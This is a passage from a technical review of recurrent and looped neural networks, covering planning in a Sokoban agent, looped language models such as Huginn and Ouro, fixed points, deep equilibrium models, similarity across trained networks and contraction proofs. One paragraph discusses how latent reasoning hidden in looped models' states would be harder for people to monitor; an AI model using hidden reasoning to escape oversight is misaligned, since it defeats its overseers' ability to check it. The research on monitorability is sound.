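If the network improves its plan over time, a delay before the first move should help. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by adding "thinking steps", in which the network saw the same board again and its moves were not carried out. Six steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and more than 16 brought a slight decline. The network solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four moves too early, probably before it had a plan for the rest.

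Bush and colleagues used probes to read the network's plan during five thinking steps, which contain 15 updates in total, and found that the probes' accuracy rose with the number of updates. They also examined the network every million moves early in training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could read a good plan from its final layer.

The network also gains time to plan in ordinary play by walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player often circles without touching a box, mostly within the first five moves, although every move carries a small penalty. At the start of such a circle, the box probe's F1 score averaged 51, compared with 68 at the same point in other games, and it then rose by 0.96 per step instead of 0.60. Six thinking steps at the start of a game removed about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced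 a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the player made the same next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. The plan in the hidden state changes before the player returns to its starting square, so this is not a limit cycle like those of the maze agents.

### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of this process to the weights. A channel is one of the numbers the network stores for every square. Some channels are "path channels", each assigned to a direction. High activity at a square in the "right" channel, for example, means the player will push a box on that square to the right. The network's convolution kernels, which combine the values of neighbouring squares using the same weights everywhere on the board, encode how each move changes a position.

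In a simplified example, a corridor has five squares, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. The "right" channel is active at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, from which one more push reaches the target. Each push to the right moves the box one square, so the next push starts one square further right. One kernel therefore copies activity one square to the right, extending the path forwards from the box to square 2. Another copies it one square to the left, extending the path backwards from the target to square 3, so the two ends meet. The real network also has negative values at obstacles, and a wall on square 3 would cancel the activity there and stop the path from going through it.

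This matches Bush and colleagues' finding that plans grow from both boxes and targets, which they compare to a bidirectional search. They also show examples in which the network starts on an obvious route and replaces it with a longer one that works. Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. Using a linear probe, they found no sign that the network stores such values, and concluded, with low confidence, that it gradually improves a plan without searching in this sense. The probe result is weak evidence that the values don't exist, since the network could store them in another form.

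### Larger boards

The kernels apply the same weights at every square, so they should work on a board of any size. The original network can't play on larger boards because its output layers accept only a fixed grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move at each square, and combined the probes' outputs into one move. They tested the result on human-designed levels without retraining the recurrent layers.

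| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 × 10, including the outer walls | 486 | 221 |
| Larger in one dimension | 203 | 38 |
| Larger in both | 484 | 64 |

The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training levels. This is strong evidence that the recurrent layers learned something more general than memorized solutions to 10 × 10 puzzles. The network could be extended to these larger levels because it was known where it stores its next move. The low success rates are harder to interpret, because the larger levels may also be more difficult, and the new output method chose the wrong move about 22% of the time even on ordinary medium-difficulty levels.

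Taufeeque and colleagues found a limit using simpler levels, in which the player only has to push boxes along a zigzag corridor of any chosen length. The network solved every level up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete path. If each kernel extended a path perfectly by one square, enough updates would complete a path of any length, so the trained network must depart from that rule somewhere.

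## Looped language models: a state that recurs over depth

The Sokoban network updates its state three times per move, and it solves more levels if it gets extra updates before its first move. Looped language models apply the same idea to text. An ordinary transformer passes each token (a word or part of a word) once through a stack of different layers. A looped model passes it through the same block of layers repeatedly, so the state recurs over depth rather than over the text. The number of loops can be increased at run time to do more computation with the same weights.

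Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, use a design with three parts:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude $P$ turns the tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. The recurrent block $R$ then updates the state $s$, which has one vector per token and starts from random numbers. After $r$ loops, the coda $C$ turns the state into probabilities for the next token. This is the usual recurrence with $i$ counting loops, except that the input $e$ is the same at every step. Fixed points therefore suit these models better than they suit networks that read a new word at each update.

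The block needs $e$ as an input in every loop, which researchers call input injection. For example, if the state is a single number with the update $s_i = 0.5\,s_{i-1} + e$ and $e = 1$, the state approaches 2 from any starting value. If $e$ only set the starting state and the update were $s_i = 0.5\,s_{i-1}$, the state would approach 0 for every input and lose the information about the question.

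### A model with 3.5 billion parameters

Geiping and colleagues' model, Huginn-0125, has two layers in the prelude, four in the looped block and two in the coda, so a pass with 32 loops runs through 132 layers. They trained it on about 800 billion tokens and chose the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32 and occasional much higher values. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

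Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the state became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The final model does use its loops, as its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests shows. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (science facts) | MMLU (many subjects) |
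|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

The effect is larger on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it solved none of them with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same data and number of parameters that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 9.0% for the looped model at the same stage. But the looped model took more computation to train, nearly as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is the best use of that computation.

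### Fixed points, orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues ran 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. The states for many tokens converged to a fixed point, but at very different speeds, and the key words of a question took longest. The states for a few tokens moved in other patterns. The state for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette went into an orbit, and the state for the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a "slider". The same token behaved the same way from different random starting states. They suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic and that drifts could count loops, but they did not change the state to test either idea.

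Orbits and drifts are rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in the GSM8K test set and found that about 0.02% failed to reach a fixed point in Huginn. The share rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots. It was 0.00% in a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. These figures depend on a threshold that Blayney and colleagues set by eye. They counted a token as settled if, for 90% of the loops, its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state. That allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point.

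They also found that, within the block, each layer's output settled at its own fixed point in three of the four models they studied, so the state followed the same closed path through the layers in every loop. This follows from a fixed point of the whole block. With two layers, if $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$ and $Y = B_1(X)$, then $B_1(B_2(Y)) = Y$. The state returns to the same value after each full update, so this path is not a limit cycle. Each pass also tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction.

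The exception was Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which kept drifting for all 128 loops. It has no input injection, and its developers trained it with four loops. Its performance gets worse beyond that number, whereas Huginn's stays constant or improves beyond its usual training range. But the two models differ in many other ways, so Blayney and colleagues trained a set of small models in which a single number $\rho$ sets how much of the old state carries over:

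$$s_i = \rho\, s_{i-1} + Be + \text{nonlinear part}$$

These models were trained with at most 16 loops. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing beyond 16 loops and the predictions got worse. With $\rho = 0.25$, both remained stable up to 128 loops. This is better evidence that stability matters than the comparison of Ouro with Huginn. However, a low $\rho$ doesn't guarantee stability, because the nonlinear part of the update also affects it. For example, the update $s_i = 0.5\,s_{i-1} + \tanh(s_{i-1})$ has a carry-over of 0.5, but its slope at 0 is 1.5, so the fixed point at 0 is unstable.

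### What a settled state saves

Every loop requires another pass through the block. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, a standard implementation also stores each token's attention keys and values separately for every loop, so memory grows with the number of loops. If the state has settled, the keys and values from the last loop can replace those from earlier loops.

Whether this works depends on training. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only the last values cut accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops. In models trained with varied numbers of loops, it changed the average score across tests by at most 0.4 points and used a third of the memory. Training also affects how well models handle extra loops. When models trained with five loops ran for 64, those trained by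 passing error signals back through all five became over 25% worse at predicting text (measured by perplexity). Those trained by passing them back through only the last two became at most 2% worse.

Researchers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. Some prefer a few loops without settling, while Huang and colleagues argue for settling because it makes many loops practical. They prove a lemma that the shortcut leads to the same fixed point as the full method if the stored values of the earlier tokens converge, the current token's update always brings two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, and a mild smoothness condition holds. The lemma assumes this contraction, and the measured accuracies are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it.

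In Huginn, later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position had little to do with how many loops it needed.

### Networks defined by their fixed point

Deep equilibrium models make the fixed point the output by design. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines them by

$$z^* = f(x, z^*), \qquad y = Vz^* + v$$

A solver searches for a state $z^*$ that the layer $f$ leaves unchanged, and a linear layer turns it into the prediction $y$. The number of steps therefore depends on the solver and is not part of the network. But the output is defined only if a fixed point exists, and there should be only one. Even a single ReLU unit, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(wz + x)$, can fail both conditions, depending on $w$ and $x$.

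| $w$ | $x$ | Fixed points | Repeating the update from $z = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Approaches 2 |
| 2 | 1 | None | Grows without limit |
| 2 | −1 | 0 and 1 | Stays at 0 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.25 | Alternates between 1 and 0 |

In the third row, the output depends on where the solver starts. *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) warns that this makes results hard to reproduce.

If $w$ is between −1 and 1, the update is a contraction, so it has a single fixed point and repeating the update converges to it. A single fixed point exists whenever $w$ is below 1. The last row meets this weaker condition, but it needs a solver that takes smaller steps. Moving $z$ only a quarter of the way to its updated value at each step takes it from 0 to 0.25, where it stays.

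*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) extends the weaker condition to many units by restricting the weight matrix $W$ so that every eigenvalue of $(W + W^\top)/2$ is below 1. The subhomogeneous models leave the weights unrestricted and instead use a suitable class of activation functions.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) brings the idea back to language models. One network proposes an output vector, and a second refines it until another update would hardly change it.

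### A settled state can still be wrong

Several looped models stop looping once further loops have little effect. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when two successive loops gave almost the same probabilities for the next token. Stopping this way hardly changed its score in a conversation test (5.56 instead of 5.63). In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) report better results from a rule that tracks how the size of the state's steps changes.

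A small last step does not always mean that the state is near its end point. If every loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $\kappa < 1$, then

$$\lVert s_i - s^* \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\lVert s_i - s_{i-1} \rVert$$

The remaining distance is at most the length of the last step when $\kappa = 0.5$, but it could be 99 times as long when $\kappa = 0.99$. If the loop does not contract, there is no such bound, and the state could keep drifting slowly indefinitely.

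When the state really has converged, more loops will change little, but convergence does not show whether the answer is right. Ren and Liu (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* using the hierarchical reasoning model, the puzzle solver that Rodrigues and Kang probed. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once it has the correct answer. This held on very hard Sudokus like those in training, but on nearly complete ones the model remained stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed with a single empty cell. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this fault.

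On other puzzles, the state settled at a fixed point with a wrong solution. Ren and Liu mapped one case in which a correct and an incorrect attractor lay near each other, with a clear border between their basins of attraction. The incorrect attractor appeared to be a local minimum in the number of broken Sudoku rules, so the state could not leave it through small improvements.

They then gave the model more chances to reach the right basin. Renaming the digits gives an equivalent puzzle that the model treats as new, and a vote over nine such versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the partly solved training puzzles and a vote over ten training checkpoints raised it to 96.9%.

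Ren and Liu conclude that the model guesses instead of reasoning. On single puzzles, its error often stayed flat for many steps and then suddenly dropped to zero, although the average over all puzzles fell smoothly. "Guessing" may be too strong, since a systematic search that gets stuck in local minima could look similar. Either way, the wrong fixed points are a problem because a stopping rule based on convergence doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Many answers from a language model are also harder to check than a Sudoku solution, which can be tested against the rules.

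### Reasoning that leaves no text

Ordinary language models often write out readable intermediate steps before they answer. If looped models work through the same steps in their hidden state, researchers should be able to find them there. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in Huginn using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They told the model to give only the answer and decoded the state after each loop into a ranking of possible next tokens.

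If the model worked in steps, 6 should have risen to the top before 7. Over the 67 problems that the model solved, the intermediate result and the final answer rose quickly and together, with the final answer generally ahead. The two changed places at around the sixth loop in most examples, which Lu and colleagues could not explain. The decoding was also unreliable. From the same state at the last layer of the block, one method gave words such as "friendships" and another gave sensible digits. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden steps. Such easy sums may also need only one pass through the block, which would leave no steps to see between loops.

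Their test on GSM8K is more informative. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and adding more loops, up to 256, did not improve it further. With written reasoning and 64 loops, accuracy was 24.9%. So the large gains that Geiping and colleagues found on these problems seem to come from loops that improve each written step rather than replace the writing.

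A more capable looped model might need written reasoning less. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving computation out of written reasoning makes a model's "thoughts" harder to interpret and control, and they call for more research before anyone deploys such systems at scale. Geiping and colleagues see an advantage in a hidden state that can hold reasoning that is hard to put into words, but such reasoning would also be hard to monitor for that reason.

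*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the successive states of its model, Ouro, agree better with the model's final output than written reasoning does. The paper presents this as a sign that the states are part of the computation that produces the answer, rather than an explanation made up afterwards. It also reports that Ouro gives fewer harmful answers when it runs more loops. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. But a state that agrees with the answer need not reveal the steps that led to it, so this agreement does not replace reasoning that people can read.

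The models known to be looped are mostly small, public research models. They include Huginn, two versions of Ouro with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, the Parcae models with up to 770 million, and converted versions of Llama, OLMo and TinyLlama with about a billion each. The architecture of large commercial models is often secret. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (April 2026) described OpenMythos, a project that reconstructs Claude Mythos as a looped transformer. Anthropic has not published the model's design. OpenMythos has no connection with the company and is partly speculation by its own description.

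## Whether separately trained networks learn the same structure

Retraining a network with the same architecture produces different weights, because training starts from random numbers. Many of the structures described so far were found by closely studying one network or a handful. If a finding also holds for other networks trained on the same task, researchers can do the analysis once instead of repeating it for each network.

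### Agreement across thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and summing whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects. For each task, they combined four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points.

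They compared the shapes that the hidden states trace out using a form of canonical correlation analysis. This method takes the main principal components of each network's states and finds weighted sums of them that correlate as strongly as possible between the two networks. If the average correlation is 1, a linear map turns one set of states into the other. For example, the correlation is 1 if one network's state is always twice the other's. It is generally below 1 if one state is the square of the other, even when both are non-negative and each therefore determines the other.

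By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by nonlinearity on all three tasks. The measure can mislead, however. On the signal-adding task, some untrained networks scored as more similar to trained tanh networks than trained ReLU networks did. An untrained network still responds to its inputs, which may be enough to produce a high correlation.

The fixed points agreed much better. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it went to. The resulting transition probabilities were very similar for all architectures. In a representative network, eight stable points held the memories, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions lay between them.

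Three independent one-bit memories would produce the same types of point. Each has two stable points and one unstable point, so together they have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points: 8 stable, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. The network that Sussillo and Barak analysed doesn't fit this pattern, since two of its saddles had four unstable directions. The comparison also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because it only works on tables of equal size. These networks made up less than 10% of the population, but they are the most likely to have a different structure.

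The sine-wave networks had one fixed point for each requested frequency, and the state oscillated around it at roughly that frequency. All the signal-adding networks had an approximate line attractor, and so did most of the sentiment classifiers. But plain networks stored the running total along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions. Removing one direction might therefore erase the total in a plain network but not in a gated one such as an LSTM.

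### Same shape, different dynamics

Procrustes distance is another way to compare shapes. If the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the states of two networks on the same inputs, the distance is

$$d(X, Y) = \min_C \lVert X - CY \rVert_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose that two networks both multiply their first entry by 0.9 and their second by 0.5 at every step. One passes through (1, 1), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.81, 0.25). The other keeps its second entry on a scale four times as large and passes through (1, 4), (0.9, 2) and (0.81, 1). No rotation turns one path into the other, so the distance is positive although the networks follow the same rule. Canonical correlation allows stretching and would rate these two as identical, but it too fails if the map between the states is curved.

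Two systems with update maps $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if a continuous map $\varphi$ with a continuous inverse translates one into the other, so that $g(\varphi(h)) = \varphi(f(h))$ for every state $h$. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which is designed to estimate how close two networks are to being conjugate.

1. Record the states of both networks over many runs.
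2. Describe each moment by the current state together with several earlier ones, which helps a linear model to capture nonlinear behaviour.
3. For each network, fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next description from the present one.
4. Compare the two matrices:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

In the example, both update matrices are the same, so a comparison of the matrices gives a distance of 0.

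Shapes can also match when the dynamics differ. The table shows two one-unit networks whose inputs happen to produce the same states, and the effect of a disturbance that adds 0.1 to the first state.

| Network | Inputs | States | States after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |
| $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$ | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.05, 1.025 |

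The two networks' undisturbed states have a Procrustes distance of 0. DSA could not tell the networks apart from these states either, because it would fit the same linear model to both. The disturbance makes it possible to distinguish the network that stores its input from the one that forgets it.

Ostrow and colleagues tested both kinds of disagreement. They trained 240 networks of 50 units each, with several architectures, on the three-bit memory task. The networks clustered by architecture under Procrustes distance, but under DSA they mixed together, with distances close to zero. For the opposite case, they took three noisy model networks that make decisions, one with two stable points, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point, and tuned the inputs to make the average paths indistinguishable. Only DSA separated the three types, because it used the noise in individual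 runs. *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry*, a workshop paper, shows that shape measures can also compare such dynamics if they include the noise.

DSA does not account for how inputs affect the dynamics, which is a weakness for networks whose inputs change constantly. In an agent, for instance, the state influences the next observation. If the second network in the table always received an input of $0.4h_{t-1}$, its recorded states would shrink by only 10% per step, and it would appear to forget slowly. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a successor that separates a network's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs. Like PCA and probes, all these measures rely on recorded runs.

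### Several solutions to one task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, report a result they call superficially opposite to that of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They began with a two-unit continuous-time network trained to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 time units. Among 10,000 trained networks, some had a stable point near the target, some had a limit cycle that passed near it, and others passed through it and then decayed to zero. The training error doesn't distinguish these solutions because it doesn't measure what happens after the 10 time units.

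A linear version shows how solutions can be separate from one another. If $h_t = Wh_{t-1}$ has to take (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps, $W$ can be a rotation by 45° or by 225°. After one step, the two networks are at opposite points, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), but both reach the target on the second step. Gradient descent can end at either type of solution, depending on the starting weights.

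Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain networks on each of three timing or comparison tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses, called Ready and Set, 20 to 50 steps apart, and must wait the same interval again before responding. Some networks start a countdown to the response at Ready, and Set moves the state back to an earlier point on the same path. If Set comes too late, these networks respond before receiving it. In other networks, Set moves the state to a separate region, and a long wait before Set leaves the state circling in a limit cycle. Both solutions work for intervals of 20 to 50 steps.

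Turner and colleagues counted the designs by compressing each network's runs into a small graph of states and transitions, much like an extracted automaton. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. A classifier could predict a network's graph from its activity on ordinary trials better than chance but far from perfectly. Two of the types behave alike on these trials and differ only after the response. Architecture also mattered, since the most common design among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks.

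The earlier study's tasks require an informative output at every step, whereas these tasks require one only at the end of a trial. Turner and colleagues suspect that this difference allows networks to solve these tasks in more ways, which would explain why the earlier study found so much more agreement. They also tested their networks on unusual inputs. On the signal-adding task, the networks differed in degree but not in kind, which fits the earlier result. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task and one loss function, and recommends repeated training runs to distinguish features that recur from those that arise by chance.

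### What makes networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what affects this variety. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: a memory of several bits, sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They measured variation in three ways:

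- For dynamics, they took the average DSA distance between networks.
- For weights, they took the distance between weight matrices after matching up the units, since renumbering the units doesn't change what a network does.
- For behaviour, they took the spread of errors on trials or delays twice as long as in training.

The table shows how each change affected the similarity between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
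|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning means that training changes a network's internal features rather than relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more feature learning. They also move the weights further from their different starting points, which helps explain why the weights end up further apart while the dynamics converge. The result for larger networks holds when the strength of feature learning stays the same. In ordinary training, a larger network often learns fewer features, and its dynamics can become less consistent.

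In one harder version of the comparison task, the networks had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign, and their dynamics became more alike. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' suspicion that requiring more output narrows the range of solutions, but it doesn't test whether the output has to come at every step.

Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar dynamics on the training task, but their errors on longer trials varied more. Huang and colleagues think overfitting may be part of the reason. An average distance can't show whether the networks vary continuously or fall into a few distinct types, and someone who wants to apply an analysis of one network to another needs to know which.

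Even if all separately trained networks learned the same structure, that would not prove the task requires it, since the training method could be the cause. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear model can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. On every task tested, this produced solutions that retained information in changing patterns of activity, as a chain of ten units does when it passes a value along, rather than in stable fixed points or slow manifolds. Some of these solutions did better than the usual ones under difficult new conditions. Fixed points may therefore be common in trained networks partly because ordinary training finds them easily.

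### Pretraining and the choice of attractor

A network's earlier training can also determine its structure. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, trained networks to guide an agent to a reward in a square room. The agent saw only the eight squares around it. Before introducing the reward, they trained the internal connections of some networks mainly to encode the agent's position, and those of others mainly to encode which wall it had last encountered. A third group kept random connections. They then trained only the output weights for the navigation tasks, so the internal structure did not change.

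| Pretraining | Slow points | Tasks it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Smooth sheets on which position varies continuously | Getting round obstacles in new places |
| Last wall met | Four separate points, one per wall | Rooms stretched to a new size |
| None | None found | Neither |

A network that tracks its position can find a new way round a bar. One that stores information about walls can use a rule such as "turn left at the north wall", which still works in a larger room. Several of these networks could do the same basic task, so success on it did not show what kind of memory they had. Since the internal connections were frozen, the experiment doesn't show whether the differences would have survived further training of the whole network.

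### Structures shared between tasks

Structures can recur within one network as well as between networks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on up to 15 tasks, with an input that indicates the current task. They define a "dynamical motif" as a pattern, such as an attractor or a decision boundary, that performs a particular computation and recurs across tasks.

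Two of the tasks require the network to remember a direction and, after a delay, respond either in that direction or in the opposite one. Driscoll and colleagues studied a network trained on both by blending the two task inputs in small steps and searching for fixed points at each step. While the stimulus was on, an unstable fixed point shifted smoothly as the blend changed, and the network's state went to a different stable fixed point for each task. After the stimulus, both tasks used the same approximate ring attractor, where the state's position represented the response direction. When the task called for the opposite direction, the network made the reversal before the memory period, so it needed only one memory for both tasks.

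The smooth change is good evidence that the rings in the two tasks are one structure, although a search in steps could miss a brief change between steps. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared structures between tasks, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired particular tasks. After learning an initial set of tasks, networks could also reuse motifs to learn new tasks quickly.

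Driscoll and colleagues consistently found that fixed points persisted as inputs changed and that tasks often shared them, but the configuration of the fixed points varied from network to network. Someone analysing a new network of this kind could reasonably look for a shared ring of fixed points, though they would have to find where it lies and which inputs move it.

### Using one network's structure to study another

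An earlier analysis is most useful as a hypothesis about the next network. For a new three-bit memory, researchers can search for eight stable points and the saddles between them, then use graded pulses to test whether the saddles mark the boundaries between the stable states. For a timing task, Turner and colleagues' results suggest testing the network on intervals outside the training range before assuming that it uses a familiar mechanism.

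A guarantee proved for one network may not hold for another with the same arrangement of fixed points, so a proof that a memory is safe has to use the weights of the network in question. The one-bit memory $h_t = \tanh(1.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$ can store either sign under a constant input of 0.1. With a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the network has the same arrangement of fixed points at zero input, but its negative stable point disappears once the constant input exceeds about 0.056. A constant input of 0.1 therefore eventually erases a stored negative sign.

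## Contraction: proving that the state forgets

One property that is easy to prove from a network's weights is contraction: any two hidden states given the same inputs move closer together at every step. Consider a plain network $h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$ whose activation function $\sigma$ has a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere, as tanh and ReLU do. Let $\rho$ be the norm of $W_h$, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Two states $h$ and $h'$ with the same input satisfy

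$$\lVert F(h, x) - F(h', x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_h (h - h') \rVert \;\le\; \rho\,\lVert h - h' \rVert$$

The input and the constant $b$ cancel because they are the same for both states. If $\rho$ is below 1, the distance after $t$ steps is at most $\rho^t$ times the starting distance. In the one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, a starting difference of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, whatever the inputs. The bound is an inductive invariant for two copies of the network run together, because it holds at the start and every update preserves it.

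In a contracting network, the effects of the starting state and of any single disturbance fade over time. If errors in the input push the state by up to $d$ at every step, their combined effect never exceeds $d(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) = d/(1-\rho)$. The recent inputs also determine the state almost completely. Miller and Hardt (2018) use this in *Stable Recurrent Models* to prove that a feed-forward network that reads only the last $k$ inputs can imitate a contracting network to any desired accuracy if $k$ is large enough.

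Contraction does not guarantee correct outputs. A network with $W_h = 0$ contracts perfectly but retains nothing from earlier inputs, and a classifier that always gives the same wrong answer can also contract.

### Why the norm is too strict and eigenvalues are too lenient

A network can contract even if its norm is above 1. For example, the matrix

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

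has a norm of about 2.1, because a difference in the second unit can produce one about twice as large in the first. But if we count differences in the second unit at ten times their size, the entry 2 becomes 0.2 and the norm falls to 0.61. The ordinary distance after $t$ steps is then at most $10 \times 0.61^t$ times the starting distance. It may grow at first, but it must eventually vanish. Finding such a change of scale is how researchers prove contraction for many networks that fail the simple test.

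Checking eigenvalues instead does not prove that the state forgets. Suppose the inputs make a network alternate between this matrix and its transpose. Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, yet some differences between states grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, point out that several machine-learning papers make the continuous-time version of this mistake by claiming that a system is stable if its Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every state.

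The norm bound can also underestimate how fast the state forgets. Chang (2026), in *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran pairs of 32-unit networks from different starting states on the same inputs, with the norm fixed at 0.9. The difference between their states fell to 2% of its first-step value by step 7, while the bound guarantees this only by step 39. Chang attributes the gap to the flat ends of tanh. Another possible reason is that the recurrent weights stayed frozen during training. If their entries were independent random numbers, the largest eigenvalue would be about half the norm, or 0.45, which is close to the measured shrinkage factor of 0.465 per step.

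### The cost in memory

A contracting network cannot store a bit forever. If one run stores a 0 and another stores a 1, and both then receive the same inputs, their states converge until no readout can distinguish them. The one-bit tanh memory can keep its bit only because its weight of 1.5 violates the contraction condition.

How long a bit can last depends on $\rho$. The table gives the limits for a single unit, $h_t = \tanh(\rho h_{t-1} + x_t)$, whose states never differ by more than 2.

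| $\rho$ | Steps until a difference of 2 must be below 0.1 | Bound on the effect of input errors of up to 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 10 |

Moving $\rho$ towards 1 allows a longer memory but weakens the protection against errors. The last bound is useless because it exceeds the largest possible difference. A contracting network can still do a task that needs memory for a few hundred steps, but the guarantee then barely limits the effect of persistent noise.

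*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) suggests a related limit for networks that are not constrained to contract. It examines whether networks can approximate a target in a way that survives small changes to their weights. They can for linear targets in which the influence of past inputs decays exponentially. For a target with slower, polynomial decay, the tolerable change in the weights shrank as the networks grew, so there may be no stable approximation.

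### Contraction in one region or some directions

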